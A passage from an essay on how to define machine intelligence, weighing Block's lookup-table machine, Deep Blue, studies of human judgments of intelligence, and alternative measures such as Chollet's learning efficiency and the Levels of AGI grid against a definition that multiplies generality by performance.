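McDermott goes further and says that if a person's unconscious method gives intelligent results, and an explicit procedure gives essentially the same results, then the procedure's results are intelligent too. Block had already devised a counterexample in 1981, aimed at the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block argues that a machine could pass and still have no intelligence.

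Block's machine takes its replies from recorded conversations. There are only finitely many conversations that two parties can type in an hour, and a large team of programmers records every one in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a recorded conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

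The machine can discuss anything that Aunt Bertha can. It even appears to learn, because its recorded conversations include ones in which the judge teaches it the rules of a new game and asks it to play. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the idea to a robot with a recorded response for every possible sequence of sights, sounds and other sensations. That robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

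If Block is right, a high product of generality and performance isn't enough for intelligence. A robot that behaves exactly as a person does gets the same scores on the same tasks, so it has the same product. Other measures based on behaviour alone also score the two equally. Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, allows an agent to be any rule for choosing actions, including a table of stored responses.

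Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, uses a similar example against Legg and Hutter. One system recognises which environment it is in and applies the best solution, which someone has already stored in it. Another has no stored solutions, so it generates candidates and compares them. The first system performs better, but Torres Montoya considers only the second intelligent.

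Block accepts that intelligent beings could work very differently from us, so his objection to the lookup machine is not simply that its workings are strange. If we traded with Martians, read their work and enjoyed their films, and then discovered that their minds worked on other principles, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He rules out only certain kinds of processing. He compares the lookup machine to Jones, who seems brilliant when he plays two grandmasters at once, until one learns that he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two are really playing each other.

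Block says that the lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, with no programmers to copy, so copying isn't the whole problem. In his view, the machine lacks a certain "richness" in its information processing, which may have to do with learning and with applying abstract principles to problems. He admits that he can't say much more than this, so it's unclear whether Deep Blue has enough richness. Deep Blue resembled the lookup machine when it drew on a database of openings that grandmasters had played. For the rest of the game, it generated possible moves and evaluated them, which is roughly what Torres Montoya requires of an intelligent system.

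A practical objection is that nobody could ever build the lookup machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

One objection is that the machine would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that programmers could save a lot of space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, or by restricting them to Basic English, which has 850 words.

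The reply is fair if the product definition is a claim about the meaning of "intelligent". It matters much less if the definition is a way of scoring machines that people can build, because none of those could get a high score by storing every answer. A machine with a separate stored response for every occasion is very close to what Descartes called morally impossible, and the number of responses it would need supports him. Breadth is therefore good evidence that a real system does something richer than retrieve stored answers, even if intelligence doesn't consist in breadth.

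The definition could also be amended so that performance takes account of the memory and computation a system uses, as Goertzel's measure does. The lookup machine would then score almost nothing. Block discusses a similar amendment, drawn from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which requires an intelligent system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. He welcomes it as a concession because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. But he doubts that it works, because some version of his machine might pass if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and people might fail if it has to be avoided altogether.

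*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that Block's case is unsound because the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, a score based on behaviour could still exclude the machine. But it is hard to say what the machine does wrong, since Block stipulates that it responds sensibly to anything. It does eventually run out of recorded conversations, but Block replies that people also die eventually, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

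### Six cases compared

The table compares the two explanations, narrowness and mechanism, for six cases.

| Case | Range and skill | How it works | Likely reason for denying it intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic only, superhuman | Follows fixed rules | Narrowness or mechanism |
| Deep Blue | Chess only, beat the world champion | Searches through millions of move sequences | Narrowness for McDermott, mechanism for many commentators |
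| AlphaZero | Go, chess and shogi, superhuman | Learns each game from its rules, then searches | Mostly narrowness |
| Honeybee | Several tasks, good at its own | Instinct and some learning | Depends on the list of tasks |
| Person with savant syndrome | Most everyday tasks, outstanding at one | Disputed | Low general ability for the person, mechanism for the skill |
| Lookup machine | Any conversation, human level | Retrieves stored replies | Mechanism |

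The calculator can't help us choose between the explanations, because it is narrow and also works simply. AlphaZero is more useful because it is nearly as narrow as Deep Blue but learned to play well on its own, so its good moves aren't copied from anyone else. Someone who finds it more intelligent than Deep Blue is probably responding to the learning rather than to the two extra games it plays, while someone who finds them equally unintelligent is more likely to be responding to their narrowness.

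A honeybee finds flowers, remembers where they are and tells other bees the direction by dancing. It does these things well, and they cover a wider range than Deep Blue's abilities, but the bee fails at nearly everything on a list of human tasks. The LessWrong post that proposed multiplying generality by performance describes insects as handling a great many situations badly, so the bee's weakness would be poor performance. Descartes would say that the bee works mechanically, like a clock.

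Descartes's view that narrowness matters as a sign of how something works fits most of the table. It explains why people are suspicious of a narrow program, and also why we would think less of a broad one if we learned that it merely looks up its answers, which narrowness alone can't explain. But it doesn't fit McDermott's rejection of Deep Blue, since he knew how the program worked, saw nothing wrong with its methods and still held its narrowness against it. If most people are like him, telling them how a narrow system works should make little difference to whether they call it intelligent. Experiments on people's judgements could test this.

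## What people and researchers call intelligent

*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025), a study of maze-solving robots, is the closest thing to an experiment on whether people care how a narrow system works. It examines whether ordinary people share the intuition behind Block's lookup machine, that two systems can behave identically and still deserve different judgments.

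Online participants learned a toy programming language made of blocks such as "move forward" and "if path to right", then watched pairs of videos. Each video showed a robot moving through a maze and, beside the maze, the program that controlled the robot, with each block lighting up as it ran. About 60% of the participants had never programmed, but they still got about 95% of the practice questions right.

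The programs in a pair differed on one of three measures and matched, or nearly matched, on the other two:

- Action efficiency is higher when the robot takes fewer actions to reach the goal. Anyone can judge this from the robot's behaviour alone.
- Representation efficiency is higher when the program has fewer blocks.
- Generalization is the share of all possible mazes that the program solves. Bigelow and Ullman estimated it by running each program on many random mazes.

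In the generalization pairs, both robots did equally well in the maze on the screen, so participants had to read the code to tell which one would solve more mazes. In the first experiment, 198 people chose "the better program" in each pair. The second experiment used more pairs and had 323 participants after exclusions. Some got the same instruction, and the rest had to choose the program that "solves more mazes". The table shows the percentage who chose the program that scored higher on the measure, where 50% is chance.

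| What differed | "Better", first experiment | "Better", second experiment | "Solves more mazes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action efficiency | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Representation efficiency | 89% | 66% | 44% |
| Generalization | 62% | 62% | 63% |

The 62% may mostly reflect how hard it is to work out a program's range from its code, so it doesn't show that people care much more about speed than about breadth. Even people asked only to find the program that solves more mazes managed it just 63% of the time. But this explanation doesn't fit well with another result. The pairs in which many people called the more general program better were not reliably the pairs in which many people recognised it as more general. Bigelow and Ullman suggest that people may have been looking for the program that solves more complicated mazes rather than a larger number of mazes.

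The preference for shorter programs is some evidence that mechanism matters apart from breadth, because the programs in each pair had the same range. But the longer program usually contained obviously redundant blocks, so participants may just have disliked clumsy code.

The study has two gaps as evidence for the product definition. Participants judged which program was "better", not which was more intelligent. Also, every program could only solve mazes, so even one that solved all of them would be as narrow as a chess engine.

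The study also came close to answering the most important question here, how people trade breadth against performance. One five-block program that follows the wall solves over 90% of the sampled mazes, but such programs are slow on most of them. Bigelow and Ullman showed people pairs in which one program won on one measure and lost on another. They didn't analyse those choices because they had no way to compare the units, such as how many blocks of code are worth one action. Thorndike and colleagues had much the same doubt about weighing range against level.

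*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) did ask about intelligence, and found that when people have enough context and mental resources, they judge others' intelligence by the quality of their plans, and otherwise by the outcomes. The product definition counts only how well a system does, so on a single task it would rank a lucky bad planner above an unlucky good one. Luck should average out over many tasks, so this is a fairly minor problem.

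### Everyday conceptions of intelligence

Psychologists have also asked people directly what intelligence is. The best-known study is usually cited as Sternberg and colleagues (1981), but it first appeared as a technical report, *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980). The researchers approached people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains, and asked them to list behaviours typical of intelligence or of unintelligence. Experts on intelligence and a further group of laypeople then rated the behaviours.

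The laypeople's ratings fell into three groups: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. The experts' ratings fell into similar groups. Breadth was not one of the groups, and the verbal group included knowledge of a particular field, which is closer to specialisation than to breadth.

Breadth does appear among the individual traits. In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Sternberg (1985) collected a new list of 156 behaviours and had 30 adults in New Haven rate how typical each was of an ideally intelligent person. He then asked 40 Yale students to sort the top 40 into piles of behaviours that tend to go together. The top 40 included "can converse on almost any topic", "has a huge store of information" and "knows what's going on in the world". In the analysis, conversing on almost any topic fell under verbal ability, along with a good vocabulary,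 rather than in a group for versatility.

This is weak evidence against the product definition, because everyone was describing people. Almost every adult can do a far broader range of things than a chess engine, so breadth on that scale doesn't distinguish one person from another, and people had little reason to mention it.

The qualities that the lists add are more of a problem for the definition. Social competence included accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes. Sternberg warns that other cultures have quite different ideas of an intelligent person, and the review *Human abilities* gives Chinese examples: the Confucian tradition emphasises benevolence and doing what is right, and the Taoist tradition emphasises humility and self-knowledge. Generality and performance cover these qualities only if someone includes them among the tasks.

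Sternberg thinks the findings support the psychologist Ulric Neisser's theory that we call people intelligent to the extent that they resemble a prototype, an imagined ideal case. Someone who matches the ideal in most ways but has a poor vocabulary is usually still a fairly good match. Strengths can therefore make up for weaknesses, as they do in an average, whereas in a geometric mean they do so much less.

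### Ratings of AI systems

Studies in which the public compares narrow and general AI systems tend to measure something other than intelligence. For example, in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues, 2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems, on agency and experience (roughly, the capacities to act and to feel).

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*. They had 270 American Reddit users read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. For about half of them, the assistant only summarised the post, while for the others it also tagged the topics and checked the facts. They separately varied whether the assistant gave a reason for its output.

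The two extra functions clearly made the assistant seem more versatile (standardised effect 0.40). Their effect on how intelligent it seemed was about a third as large (0.13) and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People who saw the assistant as versatile also tended to see it as intelligent, a strong association (0.60). But the same questionnaire measured both, so people who liked the assistant may have rated it highly on everything.

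It would be unfair to treat this as a failure of the product definition, because a system that processes one Reddit post in three ways is still very narrow. The difference between one function and three is tiny compared with that between AlphaGo and a person. The intelligence questionnaire also included a scale from "incompetent" to "competent", which sounds more like performance than generality.

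People find it hard to judge breadth and performance separately because they guess at one from the other. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people who have seen a person or a language model answer one question predict whether the same respondent will get another right. People's confidence in these predictions was a less clear guide to success for language models than for humans. Someone who sees a program play brilliant chess may similarly assume that it can do other things, and may call it intelligent partly for abilities it doesn't have.

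### A survey of researchers

Researchers should be less prone to this mistake. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey run between November 2024 and January 2025. It drew 303 complete responses from people in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields, most of whom worked or studied at universities. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of "intelligence", then those they thought language models lacked. The table gives six of the ten criteria.

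| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (handling new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Having a physical body | 23% | 53% |

Generalization is a fair stand-in for breadth, particularly breadth in what a system can learn to do, and solving problems in a familiar domain is a fair stand-in for performance. Since 86% of respondents ticked generalization and 74% ticked solving familiar problems, at least 60% must have ticked both. This supports the idea that breadth and performance both count, with breadth slightly ahead.

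Only 29% agreed that current language models were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. These results are roughly what we would expect if people require enough of both generality and performance, and think language models perform well on familiar problems but generalise badly. Højer and colleagues attribute part of the scepticism to such limitations. We can't tell from the totals whether the people who ticked "generalization" as lacking also refused to call the models intelligent, but the researchers published the responses, so someone could check. Language models have also improved a great deal since the survey, so the 29% may be out of date.

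Respondents also said which of a range of living and artificial things they considered intelligent. Almost all chose humans. More chose ants than language models, and amoebas were the only living things chosen less often than language models.

The result for ants fits poorly with the product definition. The LessWrong post that proposed the definition gave insects as an example of something that people wouldn't call intelligent. On a list of human tasks, a language model has far more breadth and performs far better than an ant. The definition could be made to fit the result by using a list of tasks that suits ants, such as foraging and building nests, but it seems more likely that many respondents were using some other standard, perhaps one that favours living things. Few of them ticked having a body as a criterion, so the criteria they ticked may not fully describe how they use the word.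 Højer and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers use "intelligence" differently for different entities.

### How to test for multiplication

People who select both breadth and performance might multiply them, add them, or require a minimum of each. An experiment to find out which would have to vary both factors and test whether the effect of one grows with the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

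Suppose that participants read about four AI systems and rate how intelligent each one is. Each system can handle either 2 or 10 kinds of task from a list of 50, and scores either 20 or 80 out of 100 on those it can handle. If people multiply, their ratings should be proportional to these products:

| | Scores 20 | Scores 80 | Gain from the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles 2 kinds of task | 40 | 160 | 120 |
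| Handles 10 kinds of task | 200 | 800 | 600 |

The higher score adds five times as much for the broader system. If people add the two factors, it should add the same amount in both rows. With G for generality and P for performance, the usual analysis fits this equation to the ratings:

Rating = a + bG + cP + d(G × P)

Adding generality and performance implies that d, the coefficient on their product, is zero, while multiplying them implies that it is positive. Strictly, the product definition also implies that b and c, the coefficients on the separate factors, are zero, because each factor should matter only in combination with the other.

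Mao and colleagues used this kind of design, but crossed breadth with explanations instead of performance, and found no interaction. They calculated that 210 participants would give a 95% chance of detecting a moderate interaction. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an interaction half as large would require about 840 participants.

However, people may compress large differences at the top of a rating scale. If their ratings follow the logarithm of the product, the higher score adds log 4 in both rows, and the interaction disappears even though people are multiplying.

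Asking people to choose between systems avoids this, because their choices don't depend on how they would use a rating scale. Suppose someone judges a system that handles 10 kinds of task with a score of 20 exactly as intelligent as one that handles 5 kinds with a score of 40. They then choose between a system that handles 40 kinds with a score of 20 and one that handles 20 kinds with a score of 40. If they multiply the number of kinds by the score, these two are also equal, at 800 each. If they add, the first choice shows that one kind of task is worth 4 points of score, so they should choose the broader system, by 180 to 120.

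A clear result in favour of multiplying would support the formula, but it would not show that people count narrowness itself against a system. Breadth multiplied by performance equals a system's total points, so someone who only adds up those points would make the same choices as someone who multiplies.

To test that, the experiment should include a specialist, such as a chess program that improves from club player to world champion to far beyond any human. If people add up points on a scale with no ceiling, they should call the program more intelligent at every step, and eventually more intelligent than a person. If they require a minimum of breadth, they should rate it low however well it plays. The experimenters would have to state plainly in the descriptions that the program can do nothing else, and ask a follow-up question to check that participants believed it.

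## Definitions that avoid the product

An experiment like that would show how people use the word "intelligent", but researchers who compare machines don't have to follow everyday usage. Several researchers have proposed definitions or measures that don't multiply generality by performance, and they disagree a good deal about whether chess engines are intelligent.

### Reporting both factors

The simplest alternative is to report generality and performance separately. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) does this with a grid. Its columns are "narrow" and "general", and its rows compare a system with people. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier proposed a single score with Hutter.

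| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

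On the grid, Stockfish, a modern chess engine, is therefore superhuman and narrow, which is a fair description. It ranks above Deep Blue, and a superhuman general system would rank above both. But the grid has no rule for comparing Stockfish with ChatGPT, or AlphaGo with a person, so it doesn't solve the original puzzle.

The generality axis also depends on the performance axis, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. The same system therefore counts as narrower when the target is higher. Morris and colleagues classify the language models of 2023 as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple coding, but as emerging general AI overall.

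A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. If "most" means just over half, a system that is superhuman at 51 tasks out of 100 and useless at the other 49 would count as superhuman and general, provided that learning new skills was among the 51. Morris and colleagues presumably want more than that, and they say classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard set of tasks.

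Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that two columns are too few because generality comes in degrees, and forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. Their scale of generality, from 0 to 5, could place AlphaGo at grade 1 and a system that had mastered a family of board games at grade 2, whereas both are narrow on the grid. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) only adds a "broad" column between the other two.

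Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile each agent on generality and three other dimensions, including efficacy, which is how much the agent can affect its environment.

| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

AlphaGo rates higher on autonomy, because it plays without human oversight, and lower on the other three dimensions. None of the four measures how well it plays, so an early version that lost most of its games would have nearly the same profile as the one that beat Lee Sedol. That may not matter much for governance, where an agent's power to affect the world is more important than its skill at Go, but the profile leaves out performance, which is one of the two factors in the product definition.

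### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce as much of it as they like by writing the solution into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying unlimited training data.

Suppose a program stores every situation it meets in a video game, along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data, some stored situation will always be close to the current one, so the program can become as good at the game as its developers want. But it gets no better at coping with anything unfamiliar.

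Chollet thought the game-playing systems of the time had a similar weakness. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

So Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

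Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The symbols mean the following:

- ω (omega) is how much the evaluators value the task.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- C is a curriculum, or course of practice and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum (Σ) includes only curricula after which the system solves the task, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses marks.
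- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It measures how far the solution goes beyond what the system started with and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before it practised.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system received during practice, relative to the length of the solution.

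Chollet measures GD, P and E by the lengths of the shortest programs involved. Legg and Hutter use the same idea of complexity to set their weights.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these quantities, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both points is "true if above zero". The system is then tested on −0.1, which is "true", so the rule fails. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but is longer. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the short rule supplies less of this longer program.

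In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.5, and each starts with a fifth of the solution, so P is 0.2. The first absorbs everything the first time, so its E is 0.8 and its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The second needs to see much of the material again. Chollet counts information again if the system failed to absorb it before, so the second learner's E is 1.8 and its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25, which makes it half as intelligent as the first on this task.

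Deep Blue scores zero. It contained its whole solution from the start, so P is 1, and it had nothing left to generalise, so GD is 0. It couldn't learn any other task, so the rest of the average is zero too. This score doesn't depend on how well Deep Blue plays, or on a ceiling or cut-off. In Chollet's view, such a finished program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper someone uses to write a proof, because the intelligence was in the engineers. Playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person only because nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong player must have been good at learning.

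Block's lookup machine, which the product definition rates as highly as a person, scores zero under Chollet's definition for the same reason as Deep Blue. However wide its range, it contains every conversation before it starts. For AlphaZero, Chollet would separate the trained player, which has skill but no intelligence, from the algorithm that trained it, which can have some intelligence.

A drawback is that the formula gives no credit for anything a system already knows. If an experienced doctor were copied exactly in an instant, the original would be scored on ten years of learning from lectures and patients. The copy would start with the whole solution and so score zero for medicine, although the two would treat every patient identically. Chollet accepts this consequence because he sees skill as only a product of intelligence, but most people would find it odd to call the copy less intelligent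 than the original.

Chollet's definition also doesn't penalize narrowness, because it averages only over a system's scope, which is the set of valued tasks that the system can learn to a sufficient standard. An algorithm that quickly learned board games but could learn nothing else would not score lower for being narrow. If evaluators choose the list of tasks instead, every task that the algorithm can't learn adds a zero, so narrowness lowers the score as it would in any other average.

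Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge and can learn the same tasks to the same standard, which rules out comparing a chess engine with a person. His practical substitute is ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each give only a few examples and assume only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and how to add small numbers.

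*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares Chollet's measure, the Levels grid and the ten-domain score from *A Definition of AGI*, and concludes that they are "not three estimates of one quantity". Stockfish, for example, is at the top of one scale and at zero on another, and each result is correct by the standard of its scale.

### Efficient optimisation across domains

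Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, also defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, but counts resources rather than information. In October 2008 he defined it as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimising means steering events towards preferred outcomes, and Yudkowsky measures it in bits. Flipping a switch to the preferred of its two positions takes one bit, and hitting a target that only one outcome in a thousand satisfies takes about ten.

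One then divides by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into building the system, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which reopened the post for discussion. Dividing by the resources an agent owns instead would mean that giving someone a million dollars made them less intelligent.

Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes definitions that each contain half of the idea. Legg and Hutter require a wide range of environments but don't mention resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as "the ability to optimally use limited resources", including time, to achieve goals, but doesn't mention breadth. A chess engine that plays well with few resources would easily meet Kurzweil's definition.

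Deep Blue wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's definition, because breadth is part of the concept. It was powerful at steering a chess game but never acted outside the board. If Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have knocked the computer off the table, which takes very little optimisation but is in a domain Deep Blue couldn't model. A tiger has the same weakness, because it will follow someone who runs and wait for someone who climbs a tree, but it can't defend itself against poisoned meat.

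Natural selection works across domains and gets impressive results, such as bees that build hives and beavers that build dams. But it is inefficient. It runs millions of real experiments where an engineer would think the problem through, and Yudkowsky considers it extraordinarily stupid by human standards. The product definition doesn't account for efficiency, so it would rate natural selection highly on both generality and performance. People rarely call natural selection intelligent, which suggests that efficiency is part of the everyday concept, though they may also withhold the word because natural selection isn't a creature or a machine.

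The definition's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how much breadth is enough or what counts as a separate domain. Go, chess and shogi might be three domains or one, so it is unclear whether AlphaZero qualifies. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, uses "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition and admits that it is imprecise.

Division also favours trivial achievements that use few resources. A timer that turns on a light achieves one bit for, say, one unit of energy. A planner that achieves 40 bits for 100 units gets only 0.4 bits per unit, so the timer is more efficient. Requiring several domains excludes the timer, but not a gadget that makes equally small improvements in many domains with equally little energy. Efficiency also may not need a separate term, since one can include it in the goals, for example by asking for a good chess move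 within ten seconds.

### Dropping the word "intelligence"

Dhar and colleagues, whose formulas for generality came up earlier, think that evaluators of AI should stop trying to measure intelligence and simply measure performance across many tasks. They separate three assumptions that people make when they call one model more intelligent than another:

- Generality: a system should do well on a wide range of tasks.
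- Stability: some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence.
- Realism: success on these tasks comes from a real property, intelligence, inside the system.

They argue that evaluation needs only generality. A chess engine would then get a low average score because it fails nearly every task, and nobody would have to decide whether it is intelligent.

Their evidence is that models with higher scores on ARC do not reliably do better on LMArena, where people choose between chatbots' answers, or on tasks such as extracting information from text. This shows that ARC is a poor guide to which chatbot people will prefer, but it is weak evidence against intelligence as a real property. People may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, and a test can measure something real without predicting how useful a system will be.

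Dhar and colleagues also imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports, and the robot plays them all. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but this does not suit three such different sports. It is unsurprising that the first robot does better than the second, since only the first was optimised for polo. Whether a common athletic ability could cover all three sports is an empirical question, but Dhar and colleagues assume that it could not.

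They have a better argument from learning theory. They prove that with n related tasks instead of one, the limit on how far a model's measured error can be from its true error shrinks by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the limit is about ten times tighter. This holds only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. Testing an engine on a thousand kinds of chess problem would help a lot in predicting how it will handle the next chess problem, but not how it would do on tasks outside chess.

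Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance. This is the plain version of the product under another name, since both are averages over all tasks. The objection that an average is too lenient towards specialists therefore applies to their measure too.

### Refusing a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to every formula of this kind. They ask us to imagine sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting each type, scoring a system on each, and combining the scores into one number. The formula might include a penalty, as Fourati's measure does, that keeps the total low if the system is severely incompetent at important tasks, however well it does elsewhere. They argue that if such a "Model X" gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

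This happened on the 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier, where GPT-5.1 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the ordinary average but behind it by the geometric mean, and neither formula was obviously wrong.

The choice of tasks is just as open. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, but it isn't clear whether this ability belongs in the same score as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out ignores a large part of human cognition, but including it means deciding how much weight to give it. They conclude that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions, as many as there are kinds of goal and environment, and that we should stop asking which of two very different things is smarter.

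On their account, a chess engine has a high capacity to achieve one kind of goal in one kind of environment, and any overall score for it would be made up. This description is hard to dispute, but it leaves unanswered questions that many people want answered. Composite concepts can also be useful without being precise. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which also has no single underlying measure. Experts would disagree about how to combine running, swimming and sit-ups into a score, but we can still say that a healthy athlete is fitter than someone who struggles with stairs.

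### When one system is at least as good everywhere

The athlete suggests a reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. If one system is at least as good as another at every task, and better at some, it should rank higher whatever weights we choose. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose that A's scores are a₁, a₂ and so on, that B's are b₁, b₂ and so on, and that the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are all positive. The difference between their weighted averages is:

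w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

If no bracket is negative and at least one is positive, the total is positive. A geometric mean can't reverse the order either, nor can any other formula in which a better score never lowers the total. So Model X and Model Y may give different gaps between A and B, but they rank the two in the same order.

The reply is correct, but it settles few interesting cases. It ranks the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol above its weaker early version, but it leaves the person and the chess engine in the ten-task example unranked, just as comparing them on generality and performance did. The same rule can't rank anyone above a pocket calculator, because the calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic.

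Unranked pairs become more common as the list of tasks gets longer. If two systems are equally likely to win on each of n tasks, independently and without ties, the chance that one of them wins on all n is:

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

For ten tasks, this is 1 in 512. Real abilities are usually somewhat correlated, which makes it more likely that one system does better on every task. But with as many dimensions as Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind, the weaker system will nearly always do better on at least one.

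One remedy is to allow a few exceptions, so that the person ranks above the chess engine if, say, winning on nine tasks out of ten is enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence as superhuman ability across "virtually all" tasks and domains of human interest, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has a similar clause.

This works for comparing one system with humans, but it can't produce a consistent ranking of many systems. The table shows four systems' scores on four tasks. One system ranks above another if it beats it on three of the four.

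| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

B beats A on three tasks, C beats B on three, D beats C on three, and A beats D on three, so the ranking is circular. In the same pattern with 100 systems and 100 tasks, each system beats the previous one on 99 tasks, and the ranking is still circular.

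A better remedy is to rank one system above another when every plausible formula agrees, even if the other system wins on some tasks. Bostrom made such a claim in 2014 when he wrote that the most advanced AI was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric" of general intellectual ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote this as an example of the linear thinking they reject, but they rely on the same kind of agreement when they call chess machines narrow by almost any plausible metric. "Plausible" is vague too, but this causes trouble only when borderline plausible formulas give different rankings.

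In the example of the person and the chess engine, if scores are capped at 1, a weighted average puts the engine ahead only when chess has more than 70% of the total weight, which hardly anyone would accept. Without the cap, an engine that scores 10 on chess comes out ahead once chess has more than 7% of the weight, and weighting ten tasks equally gives chess 10%. So people who disagree about whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than a person may agree about which abilities matter and disagree only about whether to limit how much one game can count.

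## Can generality and performance vary independently?

The formulas compared so far treat generality and performance as separate quantities, so a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. cubefox, who published the product definition on LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that any combination of the two is possible. cubefox calls this a "new orthogonality thesis" and was surprised not to know of anyone who had spelt it out or argued for or against it.

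The thesis is that generality and performance can vary independently, which is compatible with their being correlated. Home size and price are similar. Some tiny flats are very expensive and some huge farmhouses are cheap, so a home of any size can have almost any price, but larger homes still cost more on average. One good example is enough to show that a combination is possible, whereas showing a correlation requires data, and the correlation may differ between populations.

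### Programs, insects and chimpanzees

AlphaGo and its weaker early version were equally narrow, so performance can vary while generality stays the same. Humans are broad and perform well. A system that is broad but weak is harder to find.

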